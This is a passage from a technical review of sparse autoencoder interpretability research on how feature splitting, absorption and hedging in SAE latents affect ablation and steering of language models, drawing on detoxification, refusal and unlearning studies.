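The experiments with automated methods mostly show that the same grouping procedure works on many prompts, not that a single supernode does. Patel and colleagues formed new supernodes for each of their 100 prompts, so their experiment doesn't show whether a Texas supernode from the Dallas prompt would also work on a prompt about Houston.

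Birardi and Paulo's swaps come closer. They take the Texas latents from the Dallas prompt and add them on prompts about other states, which often makes the model answer "Austin". But because they add the decoder vectors directly, the swap tests only the latents' downstream effects. Splitting and absorption also affect when latents fire, so a group could pass this test and still not fire on the Houston prompt.

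Hanna and Ameisen select planning latents separately on each prompt instead of fixing a supernode's membership. They wrote the selection rule after grouping latents by hand in some of their graphs, and it picked out similar latents to the manual search. When they increased the selected latents' activations but held all other latents fixed, the effects on the choice between "a" and "an" were much weaker than when the other latents could change. These effects were as often harmful as helpful. The planning latents therefore work largely through other latents, such as those for "say a/an", as the supernode diagram suggests.

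A rule like this can handle sibling latents that activate on different inputs, because it selects whichever of them is active. But it needs a criterion that applies to all of them. Hanna and Ameisen knew which word the model should be planning, so they could check each latent against that word. A feature like "this is a harmful request" has no such simple criterion.

A fair test of a fixed group would use new prompts where a separate probe detects the feature. Researchers would measure how much of the feature's direction the group writes on each prompt. They would then suppress the group by a factor chosen beforehand and compare the effect with that of suppressing a random group of the same size from the same layers. A group for "starts with S" formed using words that activate latent 6510 would fail on "short", which does not activate that latent. Adding latent 1085 would fix this, but the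 group would then include everything else latent 1085 writes, and the next word might need yet another latent.

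## Steering that misses cases, and steering with several latents

Researchers steer a model by editing its activations while it runs, often through a single latent. To make a model less abusive, for instance, they might find a latent that fires on insults and suppress it. That latent will fail to fire on some insults because a more specific latent has absorbed the feature or a sibling fires instead. Only some kinds of edit have any effect on those insults.

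### Three kinds of edit

Let $f$ be a latent's activation on a token and $d$ its decoder vector. A researcher can do one of three things:

- **Reset the activation.** Replacing $f$ with a new value $c$ changes the model's activation by $(c-f)\,d$. Ablation is the case $c = 0$, and the supernode experiments used multiples of $f$ such as $-f$.
- **Add the vector when the latent fires.** The edit adds $\alpha d$, but only on tokens where $f$ is above a threshold. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature.
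- **Add the vector everywhere.** The edit adds $\alpha d$ on every token, whatever the latent does.

The table gives the change to the model's activation on three kinds of token that contain the feature:

| Edit | The latent fires | Another latent has absorbed the feature | A sibling fires instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | $-f d$ | none | none |
| Add when it fires | $\alpha d$ | none | none |
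| Add everywhere | $\alpha d$ | $\alpha d$ | $\alpha d$ |

Resetting can affect the cases in the last two columns if the researcher sets the latent to a fixed non-zero value even where it was inactive. The change on those tokens is $c\,d$, the same as constant addition. But researchers often reset a latent only where it is already active. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a small Gemma model by setting chosen latents to a negative value only where they were active. In one example, setting a relevant latent to zero made no noticeable difference. This result doesn't require absorption of that latent, since the latent was active on the question. Other latents may have supplied most of what the model used.

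Constant addition depends on the latent's vector, not on whether the latent fires. In Chanin and colleagues' four-feature experiment, the absorbed parent's latent still had the right decoder direction $p$. Subtracting $p$ from an activation of $p + c$ leaves the child $c$ intact, which no ablation of a whole latent could do. However, the amount subtracted is fixed, so the edit overshoots if the feature is only half as strong on some token, and if the feature is absent, the edit still pushes the model away from it.

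When a feature has split, steering with one sibling's vector may push only partly along the direction the siblings share. Suppose again that each sibling's decoder vector is $d_i = s + r_i$, where $s$ is the shared part. Suppose also that each $d_i$ has length 1, that $s$ and all the $r_i$ are orthogonal to one another, and that $s$ accounts for 40% of each vector's squared length. Adding one sibling's vector with strength 1 then moves the activation by $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$ along the shared direction. The rest of the push is along $r_i$, which may be unrelated to the behaviour.

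Summing the vectors of five siblings gives a vector closer to the shared direction, because the shared parts add up fully while the remainders partly cancel. The sum has a cosine of 0.88 with the shared direction, compared with 0.63 for one sibling, and is 3.6 times as long as one sibling's vector.

### Letting several latents trigger an edit

Conditional edits would miss fewer cases if any latent in a group could trigger them. As with supernodes, this works better for a split feature than for an absorbed one, because the group for an absorbed feature may need another latent for every exception.

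In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tested steering triggered by a group of latents in Gemma-2-2B. They looked for latents that fire often on hazardous biology text and rarely on harmless biology text. If any of ten such latents fires above a threshold, their "Refusal Clamp" sets a different latent, labelled as related to refusal, to −500. The latents that detect the topic therefore don't have to be good at changing the output.

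Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on harmless subjects fell from 57.1% to 53.5%. A simpler version, which clamped five topic latents directly, lowered accuracy to 29.9% on hazardous biology and 55.2% on harmless subjects. These are each method's best results, and they used different numbers of latents and different strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a group trigger. It is also unclear whether the model was refusing. The edited model produced gibberish when attacked with adversarial text, which suggests that such a large edit may disrupt it on these questions.

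*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) also separates the decision to steer from the vectors used. It argues that a safety concept can fragment across several weakly aligned latents, so its method steers with several directions and learns gates that control when to apply them.

### A detoxification study with two dictionary sizes

The most direct measurement of how splitting affects steering comes from *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), which steered GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B away from toxic language. For Gemma, it used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at layers 10 and 20. The models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation.

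To find toxic latents, Goyal and colleagues ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through each SAE. They took the latents that fired on the most tokens and discarded any whose descriptions seemed irrelevant. This left three to eight per layer. They then compared ablation with three versions of vector addition:

- constant steering, which subtracts a latent's vector on every token;
- per-input steering, which does so on every token of a text, but only if some token in it activates a toxic latent;
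- per-token steering, which acts only on the tokens that activate one.

The subtracted vector was $\alpha_f d_f$, where $\alpha_f$ is the latent's maximum activation on the SAE's training data multiplied by a strength from 0.5 to 2.5. The reported result for constant steering is from the latent that performed best when each was tried alone.

In Gemma, ablation lowered average toxicity by only about 0.05 to 0.08, while constant steering at the highest strength lowered it to 0.11. Much of this difference is probably because steering was the stronger intervention. Ablation removes only what the latent was contributing, whereas steering can subtract more than twice the latent's maximum.

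The conditional methods were nearly as effective as constant steering in Gemma, so failures to fire seem to have had little effect there. In GPT-2 Small, per-token steering was worse than per-input steering by 0.05 to 0.12. Either missed cases or timing could explain this. A latent that detects swear words may fire only once the swear word is in the text, which is too late to prevent it. A better test would use a separate probe to find tokens where the feature is present but the latent does not fire, and compare the methods on those tokens alone.

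Goyal and colleagues next repeated constant steering in Gemma with the wider 65K SAE. When they steered with the best latent from each SAE, toxicity was on average 0.062 higher with the 65K SAE than with the 16K SAE, across strengths and both layers. They attribute this to splitting, because they had seen the toxic latents split into narrower ones. When they instead steered with the sum of the decoder vectors of all the toxic latents they had found in a layer of the 65K SAE, scaled by the average $\alpha_f$, the gap shrank to 0.01 without loss of fluency.

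### Is splitting the only explanation?

Constant steering works the same way whether or not a latent fires, so the gap of 0.062 can't come from latents that were silent on some prompts. If splitting caused the gap, it was probably because each narrow latent's vector contained too little of the general direction for toxic language. Summing the vectors would then help for the same reason as in the five-sibling example.

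But summing the vectors also increases the steering strength. Five decoder vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 2.2 if they are at right angles and 5 if they are identical. Multiplying by the average $\alpha_f$ does not offset this. In the five-sibling example, the sum moves the activation five times as far along the shared direction as one sibling's vector does. If the sum were rescaled to length 1, it would move the activation only 1.4 times as far. Goyal and colleagues' results show toxicity falling as strength rises, so a longer vector would probably have narrowed the gap even if its direction were no better.

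Steering strength could also explain the original gap. Each latent's $\alpha_f$ depends on its maximum activation, so if the best latents in the wider dictionary had lower maxima, the same nominal strength would have produced weaker steering.

Another possible explanation is how the researchers selected latents. They considered the ten that fired on the most terms in their list. In a dictionary where each latent covers fewer words, ten latents may miss more of toxic language. That would still be a consequence of splitting, but the remedy would be to consider more latents, not necessarily to steer with a summed vector.

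Researchers could test these explanations by giving every vector the same length and also summing the toxic latents from the 16K SAE. If the wide dictionary's single vectors still did worse, but its sum did as well as the narrow dictionary's sum, the evidence that splitting causes the loss would be much stronger. The study shows that steering may weaken when a practitioner moves to a wider dictionary and keeps using one latent, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from splitting.

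### Adding a latent's neighbours

Other methods steer with hundreds of latents at once. They score every latent by how well it separates a model's activations on two sets of text, such as toxic and non-toxic sentences, and keep the $k$ highest-scoring latents. They then add a steering vector to the model's activation. This vector is the sum of those latents' decoder vectors, each weighted by the latent's mean activation, with a minus sign for latents associated with the unwanted behaviour.

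Splitting can interfere with the selection. If a feature splits into ten latents that fire equally often on separate inputs, each has a tenth of the original latent's mean activation. Their weighted vectors add up to the original latent's contribution if all ten make the shortlist, but to only 30% of it if three do.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, try to recover the missing siblings. Their method, NIFS, changes the shortlist as follows:

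1. Rank the latents by an existing score and keep the top $2k$ as a pool.
2. Take the highest-ranked latent as a core latent, and add the $\beta$ latents in the pool whose decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with its own.
3. Move down the ranking and repeat until the core latents and neighbours together number $k$.
4. Multiply each neighbour's weight by its highest cosine similarity with any core latent.

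With $k = 100$ and $\beta = 4$, the shortlist would contain 20 core latents and 80 neighbours if no core latents shared a neighbour. A latent ranked 150th could now be shortlisted ahead of one ranked 30th if its vector was close to a core latent's. If the 150th-ranked latent's highest cosine with a core latent was 0.25, it would keep a quarter of its usual weight.

Liu and colleagues added NIFS to four scores. Diffmean uses the difference in a latent's mean activation between the two sets of text, SAIF the difference in how often it fires, and STA both. SpARE uses mutual information, which measures how much a latent's activation reveals about the model's behaviour. They also tested two vectors that need no SAE: the direction of a linear probe, and contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets. These are the percentages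 of continuations rated non-toxic, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B with NIFS | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B with NIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.79 | | 62.54 | |
| CAA | 67.94 | | 70.78 | |
| Probe | 71.40 | | 63.49 | |
| Diffmean | 80.80 | 85.30 | 73.77 | 73.79 |
| SAIF | 73.10 | 74.63 | 72.86 | 73.32 |
| STA | 72.27 | 74.48 | 73.66 | 74.36 |
| SpARE | 76.55 | 77.83 | 71.27 | 75.48 |

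They also tested the method on making text more positive and on knowledge conflicts, where the model should answer from the prompt even if it remembers something different. NIFS raised the average in all 24 comparisons across the three tasks and two models. The median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points, and 17 of the gains were significant at the lenient threshold of $p < 0.1$. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, 11 of 12 comparisons improved.

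The largest gain, from 80.80 to 85.30, comes from the setting in which a high score is least reliable. With larger values of $k$, the same combination of task and score made Llama-2-7B produce meaningless text, which a toxicity classifier may well rate as harmless. Liu and colleagues used $k = 100$ there to avoid this, and their fluency measure stayed level when they added NIFS.

On detoxification, every SAE-based method beat both methods that don't use an SAE. On knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B, one of those two, CAA, beat every SAE-based method, succeeding 60.34% of the time compared with 60.09% for the best SAE-based method with NIFS. A vector computed directly from the model's activations can't lose part of a feature to an incomplete shortlist of latents, so it is a useful baseline for testing any claim that splitting makes steering less effective.

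### Are the neighbours siblings?

In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B detoxification, Liu and colleagues replaced the neighbours with latents drawn at random from the pool. NIFS outperformed this random version by 2 to 6 percentage points, so the choice of neighbours mattered. But the NIFS vector may again have been longer, because similar vectors add up to a longer sum than random ones, which partly cancel. The results also seem sensitive to the setup. With Diffmean, NIFS raised the success rate from 68.57% to 70.22% in this test, but only from 73.77% to 73.79% in the main comparison on the same model and task.

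In another experiment, they made 32 shortlists, each containing the top 50 latents and another 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of these shortlists beat the original top 100. This shows that ranking by score doesn't find the best combination, although the best of 32 draws will often look good partly by luck. The result offers only limited support for splitting, because it doesn't show that the better shortlists contained more siblings.

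The latents themselves give reasons for doubt. Liu and colleagues list the five highest-ranked Diffmean latents for detoxification in Gemma-2-2B, with two neighbours for each. A latent for strong frustration or anger has a neighbour for profanity and strong negative emotions, which fits the idea of a split feature. The cosine between them is only 0.201. The three highest similarities are between latents with no obvious connection:

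| Core latent | Neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Differing perspectives and values in relationships | Women's health issues in the workplace | 0.536 |
| Medical test results | Punctuation that marks pauses or changes in tone | 0.442 |
| Differing perspectives and values in relationships | Technical errors in programming | 0.441 |

These labels come from automatic descriptions, which may be wrong. But two latents with high decoder cosine similarity evidently aren't always parts of one recognisable feature.

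Liu and colleagues use a cosine of 0.24 as a benchmark for chance and report that the average similarity of the selected neighbours exceeds it. Six of the ten listed neighbours fall below it, including all four that clearly concern profanity or strong negative reactions, apart from one for frustration at 0.278. A cosine of 0.2 can still reflect real structure, because the benchmark is meant to be higher than almost any pair in the dictionary would reach by chance. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.2 share little. If two siblings had a common part and otherwise unrelated remainders, only 20% of each vector's squared length would be in the common part at that cosine.

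Decoder similarity also doesn't show when latents fire, so it can't establish that they have split a feature between them. NIFS can work even if the neighbouring latents haven't split a feature. It adds its vector whether or not the latents fire, so a neighbour can help whenever its own vector promotes the desired behaviour.

### Latents that detect a feature without driving the output

A latent can also steer poorly because it responds to a feature in the text but has little influence on what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure these two roles separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. For each latent, they project the decoder vector onto the model's vocabulary and take the 20 tokens it promotes most strongly.

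The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that are also among those 20. The output score comes from an intervention on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". Arad and colleagues amplify the latent and find which of its 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, they compute

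$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p ,$$

and the output score is the increase in $P$ compared with the unedited model. The edit applies whether or not the latent was active, so missed firing can't lower this score.

Few latents in Gemma-2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Latent 9508 at layer 8 fires on words such as "primary" and has an input score of 0.822, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". Latent 8827 at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. It promotes "hair", and at the right strength it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones, while many latents in the middle layers scored low on both.

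The researchers then tested the output score on AxBench, a benchmark that pairs concepts with individual latents and judges steered text for the concept, fluency and adherence to instructions. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, SAE steering scored 0.546 when they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. Without a filter, it scored 0.293 in their own run and 0.191 in the original AxBench results. Their own run is the fairer baseline, and the improvement over it is a little less than twofold. At layer 31, the increase was smaller, from 0.387 to 0.470. The filter also removes concepts whose latents fail it, so the filtered average covers an easier set. Prompting alone scored above 1.07 at both layers.

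This could explain why some latents steer poorly even without splitting. Goyal and colleagues found their toxic latents by running profanity through the SAE, which tests what activates a latent but not how it affects the output. If more of the candidates in the wider dictionary only detected profanity, steering would have worked less well even if none of them had split from the same feature. However, choosing the single best latent by its steering results already filters out many that only detect profanity. Their best latent at layer 10, less than halfway through Gemma, also worked almost as well as the one at layer 20, so depth alone doesn't reliably predict which latents will steer well.

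Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by comparing the output score of each suspected sibling with that of their sum, with all the vectors set to the same length. If one sibling worked as well as the sum, the problem would have been choosing the wrong latent. If every sibling worked poorly but the sum worked well, splitting would be the better explanation.

A latent's effect may also vary with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines how consistent a latent's downstream effects are across the contexts that activate it, and proposes that only some latents play a role relatively independent of context. A latent whose role depends more on context could fire on every relevant input and still fail to steer the model on some of them. More generally, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*,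 report a gap between how interpretable an SAE is and how useful it is for steering.

### Crowded latents need less force

Latents also differ in how large a steering coefficient they need to change the model's behaviour. In the workshop paper *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decoder vectors predict this. For latents related to refusal, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this coefficient with the latent's neighbour density, which is the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

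Latents with more close neighbours needed smaller steering coefficients. In the four Gemma-2 settings that Khan and colleagues considered well measured, the rank correlation between neighbour density and the required coefficient ranged from −0.288 to −0.546. They attribute this to the fact that pushing along one latent's vector also pushes along similar vectors nearby, so the effects add up if those neighbours also promote refusal. The neighbours of easily steered latents were more aligned with an average refusal direction, with a mean cosine of 0.129 compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of other latents. However, Khan and colleagues computed that direction from the decoder vectors of the latents they were studying, so part of the association may be an artefact of the method.

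This complicates the idea that splitting weakens steering. A split feature should produce a cluster of latents with similar decoder vectors, and on this evidence such latents are easier to steer with. This may be because a latent whose vector contains a lot of the shared part $s$ is both similar to its siblings and effective at steering the general feature. Splitting would then weaken steering mainly where the siblings' vectors are less similar.

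In the same experiments, the 16K and 65K SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B both needed an average coefficient of 3.39, and 12% and 11% of their latents, respectively, failed to reach the threshold. Unlike in the detoxification study, the steering strength at a given coefficient didn't depend on a latent's maximum activation. The wider dictionary therefore had no general disadvantage when latents were steered with comparable strength. This doesn't contradict the detoxification result, since Khan and colleagues were increasing refusal, not reducing toxicity, in an instruction-tuned version of the model. They had also discarded latents with little effect on the output, which may have removed the narrowest fragments of split features.

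Geometry is at best a rough guide, since it helped to rank latents but explained almost none of the variation in the coefficient they needed. The correlations were weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-8B showed none among the latents that responded. The automatic classifier also caught only 57.5% of refusals in a check against another judge. The result is most useful as a warning about comparing latents at a fixed strength, because a latent that appears to miss the feature may only need a larger coefficient.

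### Steering with feature families

If a feature has a general parent latent and more specific child latents, researchers could steer with the whole family. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) groups latents into such families and records how often each child fires together with its parent. Absorption would undermine this method, because a search for latents that fire together could miss the absorbing ones.

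In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead define families by meaning, using the word database WordNet. In the small model Pythia-160m, they added a direction for a family such as fruit to the residual stream at layer 6. This increased the model's preference for the correct parent category, and subtracting the direction reduced it. Random directions had less effect, but the direction for a single child, such as apple, shifted the preference by the same median amount as the family direction.

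Their theoretical model suggests why. In it, each child is $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent's direction and $r_i$ is specific to the child. Every child's vector includes all of $v$, so pushing any of them promotes the parent category. To find an advantage for the family direction, an experiment would also have to measure whether pushing "apple" makes the model favour apples over other fruit. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" differently, to mean the collapse of several children into one parent direction, so their result doesn't show how well family steering works where a parent's latent fails to fire.

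*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) removes concepts from image generators using an SAE trained so that each labelled concept has a single latent. The researchers say that when a concept is split, it takes a lot of searching to find the right combination of latents. Compared with an earlier SAE-based method, they report a 9.22% improvement in removing objects and a 28.4% improvement in accuracy when removing nine objects in sequence. Because they changed the dictionary as well as the number of latents they edited, these gains don't show that editing one latent is better than editing several in an ordinary SAE. Their edit also applies only where the latent's activation is above its average, so it still depends on that latent responding strongly wherever the object appears.

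*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) keeps a group of latents for each concept and trains the groups to be distinct. In its tests, no two groups shared a latent. A concept can therefore occupy several latents, as a split feature does, with less risk that suppressing it will also suppress another concept.

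## Steering that changes more than intended

Adding a latent's decoder vector to a model's activations moves them along every feature direction in that vector. If the latent has absorbed a parent feature, or combines features in some other way, steering with it changes more than its label suggests. Even a vector that contains only one feature can cause side effects, because changing that feature can change many things in later layers.

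### Leakage from an absorbing latent

Take again the absorbing latent from the ablation example. Its decoder vector is $d = (p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, where the parent direction $p$ and the child direction $c$ have length 1 and are at right angles. Adding it with strength $\alpha$ changes the activation by

$$\alpha d = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}\,p + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{2}}\,c ,$$

so the model moves about $0.71\alpha$ along the child's direction and just as far along the parent's.

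This may do little harm when the aim is to promote the child. The child implies the parent, so a model that is pushed towards "apple" should probably move towards "fruit" as well. Suppression is a bigger problem. To remove $c$ from an activation of $p + c$, a researcher has to subtract $\sqrt{2}\,d$, which is $p + c$. If the researcher does this on every token, the parent also disappears where it occurs with a different child, $c'$:

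| Token contains | Activation | After subtracting $p + c$ | After subtracting $c$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | $p + c$ | 0 | $p$ |
| Parent and another child | $p + c'$ | $c' - c$ | $p + c' - c$ |
| Neither | 0 | $-p - c$ | $-c$ |

By this reasoning, suppressing a "short" latent everywhere could also weaken "starts with S" on "snake". The leftover $-c$ in the last two rows comes from subtracting a constant, not from absorption.

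Real absorbing latents needn't contain equal parts of both features. Adding the vector of latent 1085, the "short" latent, with strength $\alpha$ moves the activation by $0.12\alpha$ along the probe for "starts with S" and by $0.99\alpha$ perpendicular to it. The component along the probe is much smaller than in the toy example, but the model still relied on it when the latent fired strongly. Whether it matters in steering therefore depends on $\alpha$ and on how sensitive the model is to the probe direction.

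### Subtracting the parent's direction

A researcher who knows $p$ can easily remove the leak by projecting $p$ out of the decoder vector, as in the "short" experiment. This leaves $d' = c/\sqrt{2}$. Steering with $d'$ moves the activation by $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$ along the child's direction and not at all along the parent's. Rescaling $d'$ to length 1 would make the push along the child 1.41 times as strong, so a comparison with the original decoder vector has to keep either the length or the push along $c$ the same.

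A researcher can't recover $p$ from the decoder vector alone, because any vector can be written as a sum of two others in infinitely many ways. The researcher needs a separate estimate of the parent's direction, and the linear probe that Chanin and colleagues used for their ablation would work for steering too.

A biased estimate can remove the wrong thing. Suppose, as in the toy experiment, that the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always together with the parent. A simple way to estimate $p$ is to take the average activation on inputs with the parent and subtract the average on inputs without it. But a fifth of the inputs with the parent also contain the child, so the result is $p + 0.2c$. Projecting this direction out of $d$ leaves

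$$-0.11\,p + 0.54\,c .$$

The intended push along the child has fallen by almost a quarter, from 0.71 to 0.54, and the vector now slightly suppresses the parent. In this example, excluding the inputs that contain the child would give $p$ exactly, but doing so requires labels for the child as well as the parent.

### Correlated features in a narrow dictionary

A decoder vector can also pick up extra content because the dictionary has too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if two features are correlated and only one has its own latent, that latent includes part of the other feature, an effect the paper calls hedging.

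The simplest experiments use an SAE with a single latent and data with two orthogonal features. In one experiment, feature $f_1$ is present in 25% of inputs, and $f_2$ is present in a fifth of those inputs and no others. This hierarchy would lead to absorption if the SAE had two latents, but the single latent mixed the features. Its cosine similarity with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with $f_1$, in both the encoder and the decoder.

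A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let the latent's vector be $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, and let the SAE reconstruct each input by projecting it onto this vector. If $q_1$ is the probability of seeing $f_1$ alone and $q_2$ that of seeing both features, the expected squared error is

$$q_1 \sin^2\theta + q_2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta) ,$$

which is smallest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 q_2}{q_1} .$$

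With $q_1 = 0.20$ and $q_2 = 0.05$, $\theta$ is about 13 degrees and the ratio of the two cosines is 0.24. The error falls from 0.050 for a pure $f_1$ latent to 0.038 for the mixture. If the features ever occur together, some mixture has a lower error than the pure latent. Chanin and colleagues also found that a mixture gave the lowest loss, with or without a sparsity penalty.

Steering with this latent at strength $\alpha$ would add $0.97\alpha$ along $f_1$ and $0.23\alpha$ along $f_2$. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When $f_2$ could occur without $f_1$ but was more likely with it, the latent still mixed them unless the sparsity penalty was strong. When $f_2$ was less likely with $f_1$, the latent included a negative component along $f_2$, and a stronger penalty didn't help. Steering towards $f_1$ would then suppress $f_2$.

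To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. They then compared the original latents' decoder vectors in the two versions, measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents' decoder vectors, and subtracted the amount that lay along 64 random directions. They used only the decoder because absorption changes a parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

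On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, this measure was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero, even in the widest. Random directions are a fairly lenient control because trained latents tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most, and ordinary drift during training may also follow those directions. The difference between narrow and wide SAEs is therefore more convincing than the exact values.

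In one case study, researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on CSS scripts in web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link such scripts. Before the new latent was added, steering with the "rel" latent would presumably have pushed the model towards CSS as well.

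Narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption can therefore make side effects worse. The researchers expect hedging to harm steering, but they didn't test this by steering with hedged latents.

### Side effects of a pure direction

Even a vector that adds only the intended feature can have side effects, because later layers respond to that feature. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) give an example from Gemma-2-2B in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. Latent 12904 fires on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January", but when they steered with its vector, the model wrote the digits of years.

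They found this by letting the steered model write text, running that text back through the model and an SAE, and comparing each latent's average activation with its average on unsteered text. Of the ten latents that increased most, eight concerned numbers or the space before them. The other two had no clear pattern but fired very often. A year commonly follows a month in a date, so even a pure "month" direction could produce this result. Steering with another latent, which fires on "say", increased the activity of one that fires on "hello".

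The month example is hand-picked, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the vector also contains a direction for "a year comes next". Projecting out such a direction and steering again would test this. If years still appeared in the output, later layers would be producing them from the month.

The same test applies to the other sources of unwanted change:

| | Absorption | Hedging | Downstream effects |
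|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted content in the vector | a parent feature | a correlated feature, added or subtracted | none |
| Main cause | pressure to use few latents | too few latents to reconstruct every feature | the model's own later computation |
| In a wider dictionary | usually worse | usually better | no direct change |
| After projecting out the unwanted direction | the effect should shrink | the effect should shrink | the effect should remain |

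To distinguish absorption from hedging, the researcher has to look at when latents fire, because both put an extra direction into the vector and the projection can't separate them. In absorption, the parent feature has its own latent, which doesn't fire where the child feature is present, whereas in hedging the extra feature has no latent.

A fair comparison would also include a control vector made by removing a random direction, with the same loss of length. It would need to measure some outputs that depend on the unwanted feature, such as the first letters of unrelated words for a "short" latent.

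### Decomposing latents with a second dictionary

A probe can reveal a parent only if the researcher already suspects which one to look for, whereas a meta-SAE needs no list of candidates. Leask and colleagues built one by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 Small SAE instead of on the model's activations. The second SAE reconstructs each decoder vector from about four of its own 2,304 vectors, called meta-latents. Because there are far fewer meta-latents than latents, it has to learn directions that many latents share.

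The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder vectors. To check whether the meta-latents made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Bart, Michael and Patrick published more of the detail in an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Their meta-SAE decomposed the latent for "Einstein" as follows:

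| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

If the six directions were at right angles to one another, they would account for only about 37% of the vector's squared length. The rest may include something specific to Einstein, or parts that the meta-SAE failed to find. The decomposition also isn't unique. The smaller SAEs had latents for similar parts, and replacing the meta-SAE's vectors with the closest latents from those SAEs and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse.

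The sixth part looks like absorption because the latent for a specific word contains a general first-letter feature. A latent for "rugby" similarly contained a part for words starting with R. But a meta-SAE decomposes only decoder vectors, so it can't show whether a "starts with E" latent exists and fails to activate on "Einstein". These results therefore only suggest absorption, though they are evidence of composition.

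One example of splitting fits the idea that sibling latents consist of a shared part and a remainder. An SAE with 24,576 latents had a "talk" latent made up of a single meta-latent for talking or speaking. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, the "talk" latent had split into seven. Bart and colleagues list the meta-latents in six of the seven. All six include the original one, and five also include others, such as "verbs used as nouns" or "let's". However, this meta-SAE was trained on dictionaries of eight sizes at once, so broad directions that recur across sizes were more likely to get a meta-latent.

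*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) shows why running a composite vector through the original SAE's encoder to see which latents fire can be misleading. Steering vectors are much smaller in norm than the activations on which an SAE trains, so the encoder's bias can outweigh the vector. For one steering vector, meant to change corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), the five most active latents were nearly the same as for a vector of zeros. Scaling up the vector doesn't fully solve this, because making a steering vector by subtraction cancels out components that ordinary activations have.

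*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a latent in GPT-2 Large whose inputs were also mixed. It fired on "too" both where the word meant "excessively" and where it meant "also". Training that penalised easily decomposed decoder vectors produced separate latents for the two meanings. Levinson argues that steering with a mixed latent would affect unrelated contexts, but did not test steering. The experiments measured how often latents fire together and how easy they are to describe.

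### Steering with the parts

Bart and colleagues did test whether the parts of a composite latent can steer separately. Their 49,152-latent SAE for GPT-2 Small has one latent for Tokyo and another for Paris. On prompts about Tokyo, they first set the Tokyo latent to zero and the Paris latent to its usual activation on text about Paris. These are the log-probabilities of some of the answers:

| Answer | Before | After swapping the latents |
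|---|---|---|
| Country: Japan | −11.1 | −19.3 |
| Country: France | −16.9 | −10.0 |
| Language: Japanese | −9.6 | −14.1 |
| Language: French | −16.4 | −9.9 |

The swap changed every attribute tested, including the continent and the currency, so using it to change Tokyo's language would also have made the model place Tokyo in France. Using a combination of meta-latents instead, the researchers made the model associate Tokyo with French and the Euro but still place it in Japan.

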